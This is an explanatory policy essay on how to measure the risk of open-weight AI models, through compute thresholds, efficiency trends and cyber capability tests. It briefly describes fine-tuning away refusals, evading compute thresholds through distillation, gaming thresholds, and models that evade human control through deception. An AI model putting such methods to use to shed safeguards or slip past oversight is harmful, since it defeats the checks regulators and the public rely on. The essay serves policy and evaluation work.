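# Measuring the risk of open-weight AI models in ways that stay valid over time

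## The question and what a lasting measure has to do

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a host runs. Since 2023, several governments have looked for a way to tell which open-weight models are dangerous enough to need special treatment. They have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training, the model's size and its test scores, but such measures can quickly become outdated.

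In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, requested public comment on this problem in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Question 8 is about how to make plans today that will still be useful later. In part 8b, NTIA asked whether training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a useful basis for thresholds in the long term. Its example was the cutoff of 10^26 operations in an executive order from October 2023. In part 8c, it asked whether there are more robust metrics that will "stand the test of time", and whether officials should also look at models outside the order's category of "dual-use foundation model".

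### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers that turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer sets them through training, which means running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights to bring the output closer to some objective. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to change what it does. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. NTIA's report following the request, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), predicted that this gap would keep widening.

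A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or the power to close a user's account.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can alter the model, for example by fine-tuning away its refusals, and share the altered copy. The download also does not include the developer's filters. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, with carefully worded prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers offer. But the developer of a closed model can respond by screening what users send or by mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. NTIA found that these remedies do not work reliably on published weights.

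No one can recall an open-weight model after its release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep and share their copy. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could withdraw the file.

Nobody sees all the use of an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own machines. This privacy benefits a hospital that does not want to send patient records to a software company, but it also hides misuse. Some use is still visible, since very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal means such as takedown requests are more effective.

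### The legal category

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the official text of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under its section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from the data itself, for instance by predicting the next word, so that nobody has to label the examples).
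- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or it might evade human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer supplies safeguards against those uses.

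That sentence and the words about easy modification suit open-weight models well, because they concern what a model could do in other people's hands. But a model has to meet every condition in the definition, so one below the parameter floor is excluded however dangerous it is. The floor is simple to check. Only the last condition concerns harm, and checking it takes tests and a judgment about what counts as "easily". The cutoff of 10^26 operations appeared elsewhere in the order, not in the definition. It was the provisional threshold for requiring developers to report to the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could change it.

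### NTIA's answer, and federal policy since

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It considered three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

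The recommendation was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. The agency gave the example of AI models that let more people make a weapon. One indicator is the training a person would need, from a specialised doctorate down to none. Another is where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. The two indicators form a grid, and each cell lists responses. If a person with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon, but only with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the listed response is to do nothing. If the same person could use a lightly regulated supplier, the response is to restrict either certain classes of model or the materials.

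On part 8b, NTIA accepted counts of operations or parameters as rough estimates of capability, useful for an initial screening of models that deserve a closer look, but warned that technical progress may gradually make "any numerical metric" outdated. It therefore listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the model's architecture, its performance on particular tasks, and the number of people and systems that use it or that it affects. NTIA did not weight the factors, because the importance of each depends on the situation. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but a developer cannot use it to determine in advance whether a rule applies. NTIA also conceded that unless research and monitoring improve, the evidence that would justify restricting models may arrive only after they have been released.

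President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, including its legal category and reporting threshold, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration has since leaned towards promoting open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by FedScoop, calls for "leading open models founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) explains that the plan ascribes "geostrategic value" to American open models because businesses and researchers around the world might build on them.

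A federal threshold returned in a different form in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

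The White House's testing framework for AI models appears to exclude open-weight models. White House officials told AI companies this in August 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) gave the same account from its own sources, but said the exclusion applies "at least for now". The White House did not comment, and the framework may stay private. Later that month, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

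The controls that Washington did impose in 2026 applied to closed models, chips and data centres. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A developer that had already published its weights could not have cut off access in this way. On 16 November a Commerce rule tightened limits on advanced chips and on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026). There was also talk of adding Chinese publishers of open-weight models to the Entity List, the government's register of foreign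 firms under export restrictions, over allegations of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that Washington had listed no company on those grounds, and described bans on government purchasing rather than a general ban.

As of mid-November 2026, developers in the United States may publish weights without a federal licence or a mandatory federal test. This is odd from the standpoint of measurement, because the voluntary tests before release cover models that a developer could later withdraw and leave out open-weight models, which it could not. Some officials have considered restrictions on open weights, so the exemption may not last. The 10^26 figure reappears as one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls of October 2026, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's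 proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

### Risk as a sum

It helps to write down what a measure of risk would ideally measure. For a given release, over a year say,

R = Σₕ pₕ × sₕ

where h runs over the possible harms, pₕ is the probability that the release leads to harm h, and sₕ is how severe that harm would be. The probability splits further into pₕ = aₕ × qₕ. Here aₕ is the chance that somebody attempts the harm with the model, and qₕ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if there is one. Defences work mainly on qₕ and sₕ: a patched computer system makes success less likely, and a good hospital makes an outbreak less deadly.

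The sum is hard to use directly because it can depend mostly on the probability of a rare catastrophe, which nobody can estimate from experience. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release carries a 1% chance of a wave of fraud costing $1 billion and a 0.001% chance of an epidemic costing $10 trillion. The expected losses are $10 million and $100 million, for a total of $110 million. If the true probability of the epidemic is ten times higher, the total rises to about $1 billion.

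Regulators therefore resort to measuring proxies, things they expect to track risk. The debate centers on four of them, and each covers a different part of the sum.

| Measure | What it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No term directly; it roughly predicts qₕ through general ability | aₕ, sₕ, and all differences between one harm and another |
| Capability evaluation (a test on tasks chosen to stand for a dangerous activity) | Part of qₕ for the harm in question, under test conditions | aₕ, sₕ, harms without a test, and obstacles outside the model, such as getting materials |
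| Marginal risk (what a release adds to the risk from models and tools already available) | The change in pₕ, and ideally in sₕ, against a baseline | No term in principle, but the world without the release is always an estimate |
| Reach (how widely people download, adapt and use the model) | The number of people in a position to attempt something, a loose ceiling on aₕ | qₕ, sₕ, and the intentions of users |

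None of the four is a good measure of severity. Evaluators mostly account for severity when they choose which harms to examine, which is why so much testing concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Two problems of time

Every term in the sum can change over the years. People who say a metric "ages" may mean either of two things.

One problem is threshold drift, in which a fixed threshold catches a changing set of models because later models reach the same abilities by other routes. This happened to the parameter floor in Executive Order 14110 within months. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters, was above the floor. Llama 3 8B, which came out after the order, has 8 billion and is below it, yet NTIA pointed out that it beat the older model on a number of benchmarks. Benchmark scores don't measure harm, but if the floor was meant to pick out the more capable models, it had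 begun to pick the wrong one of these two.

The other is post-release change, in which the original weights stay the same but the risk changes because the world around them does. In NTIA's weapon grid, for example, the entry is to do nothing about a model that would let a person with a specialised master's degree make the weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier. If a legislature then relaxes the controls on those materials, the same model moves to a cell where the options are to restrict models of its class or to restrict the materials. New software tools, cheaper computing and a fine-tuned copy that someone posts online can also raise the risk, while better defences lower it.

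Drift and post-release change also need different remedies. A regulator can deal with drift by changing the number that applies to the next model, as the Secretary of Commerce had the power to do under the old order. That has no effect on a model already on thousands of hard drives. To deal with post-release change, a regulator has to either allow a margin before release for what others may later do with the model or act on something other than the weights, such as the materials in NTIA's example.

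Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference in August 2026 that a regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the process, The Straits Times reported. The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, since even the parameter floor lasted longer, but his complaint is fair against rules that fix a number and provide no way to revise it.

### Six tests of a measure

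The facts about open weights, the sum and the two problems of time together suggest what to ask of any proposed measure.

1. *It tracks harm.* A higher reading should go with a higher value of some pₕ × sₕ. A measure can predict general ability very well and still fail here, if the ability has little to do with what stops people from causing the harm.

2. *Someone can know it before release.* This follows from the fact that nobody can recall the weights. It also pulls against the first test, because attempts at misuse happen only afterwards, and so the best evidence about aₕ comes too late for the decision to publish.

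3. *It survives modification.* The reading should say something about the model after a determined user has fine-tuned it and connected it to other software. A test of the model as the developer ships it, refusals and all, may describe a version that the people of most concern will not be using.

4. *It keeps its meaning over time.* The same reading should stand for about the same danger in five years, or there should be a known way to convert old readings into new ones.

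5. *It is hard to game.* Once a duty depends on a number, developers have a reason to land on the convenient side of it. They might stop training just short of a cutoff, or train on questions that resemble the test. A classified test like the one in Executive Order 14409 is harder to train towards, but outsiders cannot check whether its threshold still makes sense.

6. *Small developers can afford it.* Publishers of open weights include non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as well as Meta and Google, and NTIA warned that the obligations that come with monitoring could be costly for smaller companies especially. A months-long laboratory trial might be the most accurate measure available and still be out of reach for a university group, which would then have to give up the release or hope that somebody else pays.

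## Training compute as a first filter

Someone has to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for making that decision. They do not think it should determine what a developer must then do about the risk.

The argument that compute tracks risk rests on three correlations. Larger training runs reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people are likely to use them more widely, so their failures matter more. Each correlation is loose, so Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk".

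The practical advantages of using training compute are easier to defend. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers plan it carefully and know in advance roughly how much compute it will take. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can make a model score badly on a benchmark on purpose, but with a given set of methods they cannot cut its training compute without making it worse.

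A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few university groups could spend close to either amount.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, similarly treats thresholds as a practical device. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that Pistillo and colleagues also want capability tests and monitoring after release, so even defenders of compute thresholds do not propose relying on them alone.

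### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from the work that each parameter does on each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

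Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Estimating training compute takes more care for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the total by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times too much, and would put the model well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 instead of well below it. A rule therefore has to specify which parameters count.

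An inspector can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the inspector has to scale the result down. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Meta's chips ran at roughly 40% of full speed, which brings the figure to 4.4 × 10^25, about 15% more than the formula gives.

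A gap of 15% matters only for a model close to a threshold. Heim and Koessler don't worry much about such details because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their cost estimate is less reliable, since Meta's chip-hours at $1.80 each come to $55 million, roughly double what the estimate implies for a run of that size.

Experts and regulators disagree about how much of the training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, called pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage and later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Counting fine-tuning would also require each of the many downstream developers who fine-tune the same model to measure it again. A recital in the EU AI Act, however, includes both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic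 data. The narrower count made more sense in 2024 than it does now, because it predates reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers of these models put far more compute into training after the main run.

### Two models on the wrong sides of a line

Llama 3.1 405B took more than 11 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. If compute tracked ability closely across developers, Llama should be much more capable.

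DeepSeek's technical report compares the two models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, Llama scores 88.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scores 88.5%. DeepSeek-V3 leads by 59.1% to 51.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 90.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A threshold of 10^25 exempts DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, even though the two have similar general ability and DeepSeek-V3 is stronger at science and mathematics.

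DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, and none of the three tests measures harm. Its count is also incomplete, because DeepSeek used outputs from another of its models, R1, in the later stages of training. Still, the example is evidence against using training compute alone to sort open-weight models by ability. Z.ai's GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens by its developer's account. That makes about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is also under 10^25, even though GLM-5 came out more than a year after DeepSeek's model.

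Compute handles one case better than the old US parameter floor, which covered Llama 2 70B but not the newer and stronger Llama 3 8B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so their training compute is close, at 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute threshold would most likely have covered both models or neither.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act has the most demanding of the general compute thresholds now in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.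 Ansari lists the threshold as still in force in September 2026.

The threshold matters to open-weight developers because the Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but only until a model counts as a systemic risk.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that can generate language, images or video will normally count as general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. A fine-tuning run at the usual 1% of the original compute would use 3.3 × 10^22, so almost nobody who fine-tunes an open-weight model will exceed that threshold, however much the fine-tuning changes the model's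 behaviour.

California and New York use a higher threshold of 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and puts its heavier duties on developers with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Executive Order 14110 had the same general threshold, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

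All three of the large open-weight models worked out above fall below 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of them above 10^25.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Heim and Koessler are right to call compute a durable unit in the sense that an operation will be the same in 2035 as it is now. But developers keep learning to get more ability out of each operation, which is the main cause of threshold drift. How serious the drift is depends on how fast they improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of published estimates in which the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

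The low end comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The study's 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

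Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, by the method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then related each model's place on that scale to its compute:

ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability a developer gains by adding compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same methods. Three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, provided enough data, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant ability, this rise reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

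A small error in k causes a large error in this result because k is a divisor inside an exponential. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to discard it.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's 2025 work on catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later models need to match a level that a leading model has already reached. He estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

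These studies measure somewhat different things. Predicting text is a narrower skill than passing a range of tests, and developers can raise test scores through fine-tuning that has little effect on prediction. The studies also cover different years, and the data behind the lowest estimate stop in 2023, before reasoning models arrived. Catching up should also take less compute than reaching a level of capability first, because a follower already knows that the level is reachable and often roughly how to reach it.

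Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because much of the compute behind such a model's ability went into the model whose outputs it learned from. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring scientific progress, but a regulator has less reason to do so, because anyone can misuse a distilled open-weight model that falls under the threshold. Estimates that exclude distillation are therefore probably too low for enforcing a threshold.

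Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the drift may be slower for small models. According to Tadepalli, they retrained old designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it depended on scale. The gain available at any size was only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If this is right, a developer with a small budget has gained much less from the field's progress than the headline rates suggest.

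Suppose a model trained today with 10^26 operations is just dangerous enough to need a closer look. The compute needed to reach the same ability in three years is 10^26 operations divided by the cube of the yearly efficiency gain. The costs below are based on Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations and ignore any fall in chip prices.

| Yearly gain | Equivalent of today's 10^26 after three years | Rough cost of the chips |
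|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |

If the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls 3 times a year, a regulator could keep up by revising the threshold annually. At 6 times a year, the compute needed would come within a factor of five of the EU's threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. At 60 times a year, somebody could train the model on one A100 chip in about two and a half weeks at full speed, and no compute threshold could work. Barnett makes the same point about a dangerous model that needs only a single consumer graphics card.

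The last row is hard to believe as a forecast because it requires a 216,000-fold reduction in training compute over three years, and a pace measured while followers are catching up may not last that long. But the rows differ by a factor of 8,000, and nobody knows which is closest, so a regulator who fixes a threshold for three years runs a large risk of getting it wrong.

### Ability that never enters the count

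Some ways of making a model more capable add little to measured training compute. Ansari cites four from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when running it. The last, called inference scaling, needs no further training.

In its simplest form, the user asks the same question many times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

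1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

which reaches 87% at 100 attempts. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would come to roughly 7.4 × 10^16 operations, less than a forty-millionth of its training compute.

Repeated attempts are more useful when the user can recognise a correct answer. Somebody looking for a software flaw can run each attempted exploit to see whether it works, while somebody with 100 laboratory protocols would have to try them in a laboratory. Repeated attempts should therefore increase the danger of cyberattacks more than the danger of biological weapons, and counting training operations cannot show this difference.

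Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem at length before they answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the ratio surely varies from task to task. Whatever the exact ratio, open weights pose a difficulty because the developer fixes the training compute before release, while each user decides afterwards how much to spend on running the model, and running it gets cheaper as chips do.

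Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. To allow for future improvements, they suggest that regulators set the threshold about ten times below the level of concern, for example at 10^25 if that level is 10^26. Open-weight models need a margin of this kind. In 2024, Heim and Koessler also doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. Reasoning models give some reason to question that view. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, which they attribute to the spread of these models.

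A compute filter can also miss distilled models, because the figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, its reasoning model. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

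Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, training the small model on them once would take only about 3.4 × 10^20 operations, which would cost a few hundred dollars at Heim and Koessler's prices. Mathematics contests suit this method unusually well, and the small model may not have matched DeepSeek-V3 in general. But a particular skill can be moved into a much smaller model with almost no countable compute, and misuse may need only one skill.

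New York's legislature tried to close this gap in a bill it passed in June 2025. The bill extended the definition of a frontier model to models distilled from one, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's small models would have been far too cheap to qualify.

### Whether a better number would help

Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (both quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Ansari summarises her view as being that the relationship is not monotonic, meaning that more compute does not reliably bring more risk. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after her essay, illustrates the point.

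Defenders of thresholds reply that she mistakes their purpose. Heim and Koessler say that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can do and misdescribes the laws that use them. Under both the EU's Act and the old US order, crossing the threshold mainly led to notification and testing, and did not by itself forbid anything. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the same arrangement, in which compute determines which models are evaluated and the results determine whether they can be deployed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want ways to replace the metric as well as the cutoff.

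The argument that compute is "only a trigger" for further testing handles false alarms much better than missed dangers. The developer of a harmless model that is caught by the threshold only has to run some tests, but a dangerous model that is missed never reaches the second stage. Officials could still correct that mistake later with a closed model, but not with an open-weight one, so the argument is weaker for open weights.

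The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise it regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly. The paper proposes this for a limit on training, but the same method would work for a rule about release. The threshold would then depend on the tests, so it would become unreliable if they stopped measuring capability well.

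Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators might learn that models above it are harmless. Society might get better at withstanding attacks, so that the same ability does less damage. Chips also get cheaper. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so more small developers cross a fixed threshold over time. But cheaper training doesn't make a model safer, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising the threshold to relieve those developers means accepting more risk.

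They also mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. This may suit a regulator who worries mostly about unprecedented abilities, but it would be a poor choice for open weights. As long as the largest training runs keep growing, the threshold rises every year, and open-weight developers who always use less than a tenth of the largest model's compute would never reach it, even as their models acquired abilities that had once been worrying enough to justify testing.

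Lowering the number, however, would catch harmless models. In the middle row of the table, today's 10^26 falls to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that nobody would now single out as dangerous, would be above that line at 8.4 × 10^23. A rule could avoid this by applying each new number only to models trained after a certain date. But it would still catch new models from developers who used outdated methods, or who spent the compute on a language or subject with little bearing on serious harm. Compute cannot distinguish these from the efficient models the lower number is meant to catch.

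How much this matters depends on what the second stage requires. A form stating the model's size and intended use would be a minor nuisance even for a university group. But a full evaluation that cost $320,000 would double the bill for a developer who had spent that much on chips.

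## Tests of dangerous capability

Capability evaluations test models directly for dangerous abilities, so a regulator who doubts that compute tracks danger can use them instead. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would face the same tests despite the elevenfold difference in their training compute, and so would a small distilled model that a compute filter misses.

The tests have to be specific because general ability does not reliably predict any one dangerous capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, found the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with the best US models in mathematics. In cybersecurity it was closer to GPT-5, a model eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A model can also be better at hacking than its general ability suggests. Z.ai trained its open-weight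 model GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### From a threat to a decision

A test score means little without an argument about how the model could lead to harm. That argument starts with a threat scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, a target and a way of doing damage. Evaluators look for the step that holds such attackers back, choose a task to represent it, score the model on that task and compare the score with a cutoff. Someone then decides what to do about the release, and that decision, like every stage before it, involves judgement.

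The choice of attacker in the scenario matters as much as the choice of harm. A model that writes competent attack code adds little to a state's hacking unit, which already employs people who can write it, but it may add a lot to a criminal gang that has nobody with that skill. If nobody writes a scenario for a particular harm, that harm isn't tested.

The step that holds attackers back limits how much a model can contribute. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through three steps, so that the chance of success is

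q = q₁ × q₂ × q₃

where q₁ is the chance of making a workable plan, q₂ the chance of doing the practical work, and q₃ the chance of getting past everything else. With invented values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4, q is 1%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise q to 2%, while one that did the same for the practical work would raise it to 20%. Evaluators who tested planning because it is easy to test on a computer would be measuring the wrong step. Nobody knows these values for a real biological attack, so the choice of step depends largely on expert opinion.

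Evaluators need a safe substitute for the dangerous step they want to test. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular used three sets of tasks: short technical problems, simulated attacks with many stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. In biology and chemistry, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models write laboratory protocols and compares the results with the work of people with doctorates. Writing a protocol requires knowledge but no manual skill, so the test is a good measure of risk only if knowledge is what attackers lack.

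A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets, how long it may work, and how evaluators combine the results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level. A model that failed all eight could still average 89%, which would be misleading if the scenario required expert skill. AISI avoids this problem by also comparing models at each of its four levels of difficulty.

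A cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. Executive Order 14110 used the phrase "substantially" lowering the barrier for non-experts, which left the evaluator to decide how much was substantial. Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A regulator who waited for tests to show danger would have allowed the same models to be released without those safeguards.

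The last step is deciding about release, and the right decision can differ between open-weight and closed models with the same score. An open-weight developer cannot count on filters or monitoring after release, so it has to rely more on delaying or withholding the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The delay gave Z.ai time for more testing, but users could still alter the model once they had the weights.

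### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it in between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tester gives the model a known vulnerability, and the model tries to turn it into a working attack, or exploit. The model earns credit for milestones such as making the program crash, reading and writing its memory at will, and controlling what it does next. The top milestone is running any code the attacker chooses, which is enough to take over the target.

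Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for Z.ai's earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the top milestone on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

The US models lead by a factor of about 2.4 if partial progress counts, and by 49% to zero if only complete exploits count. The better figure depends on the scenario, since an expert might be able to finish a half-built exploit but a novice probably could not. The score of zero out of 41 could also be partly due to luck. If the vulnerabilities were a random sample, a model able to exploit 7% of similar ones would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

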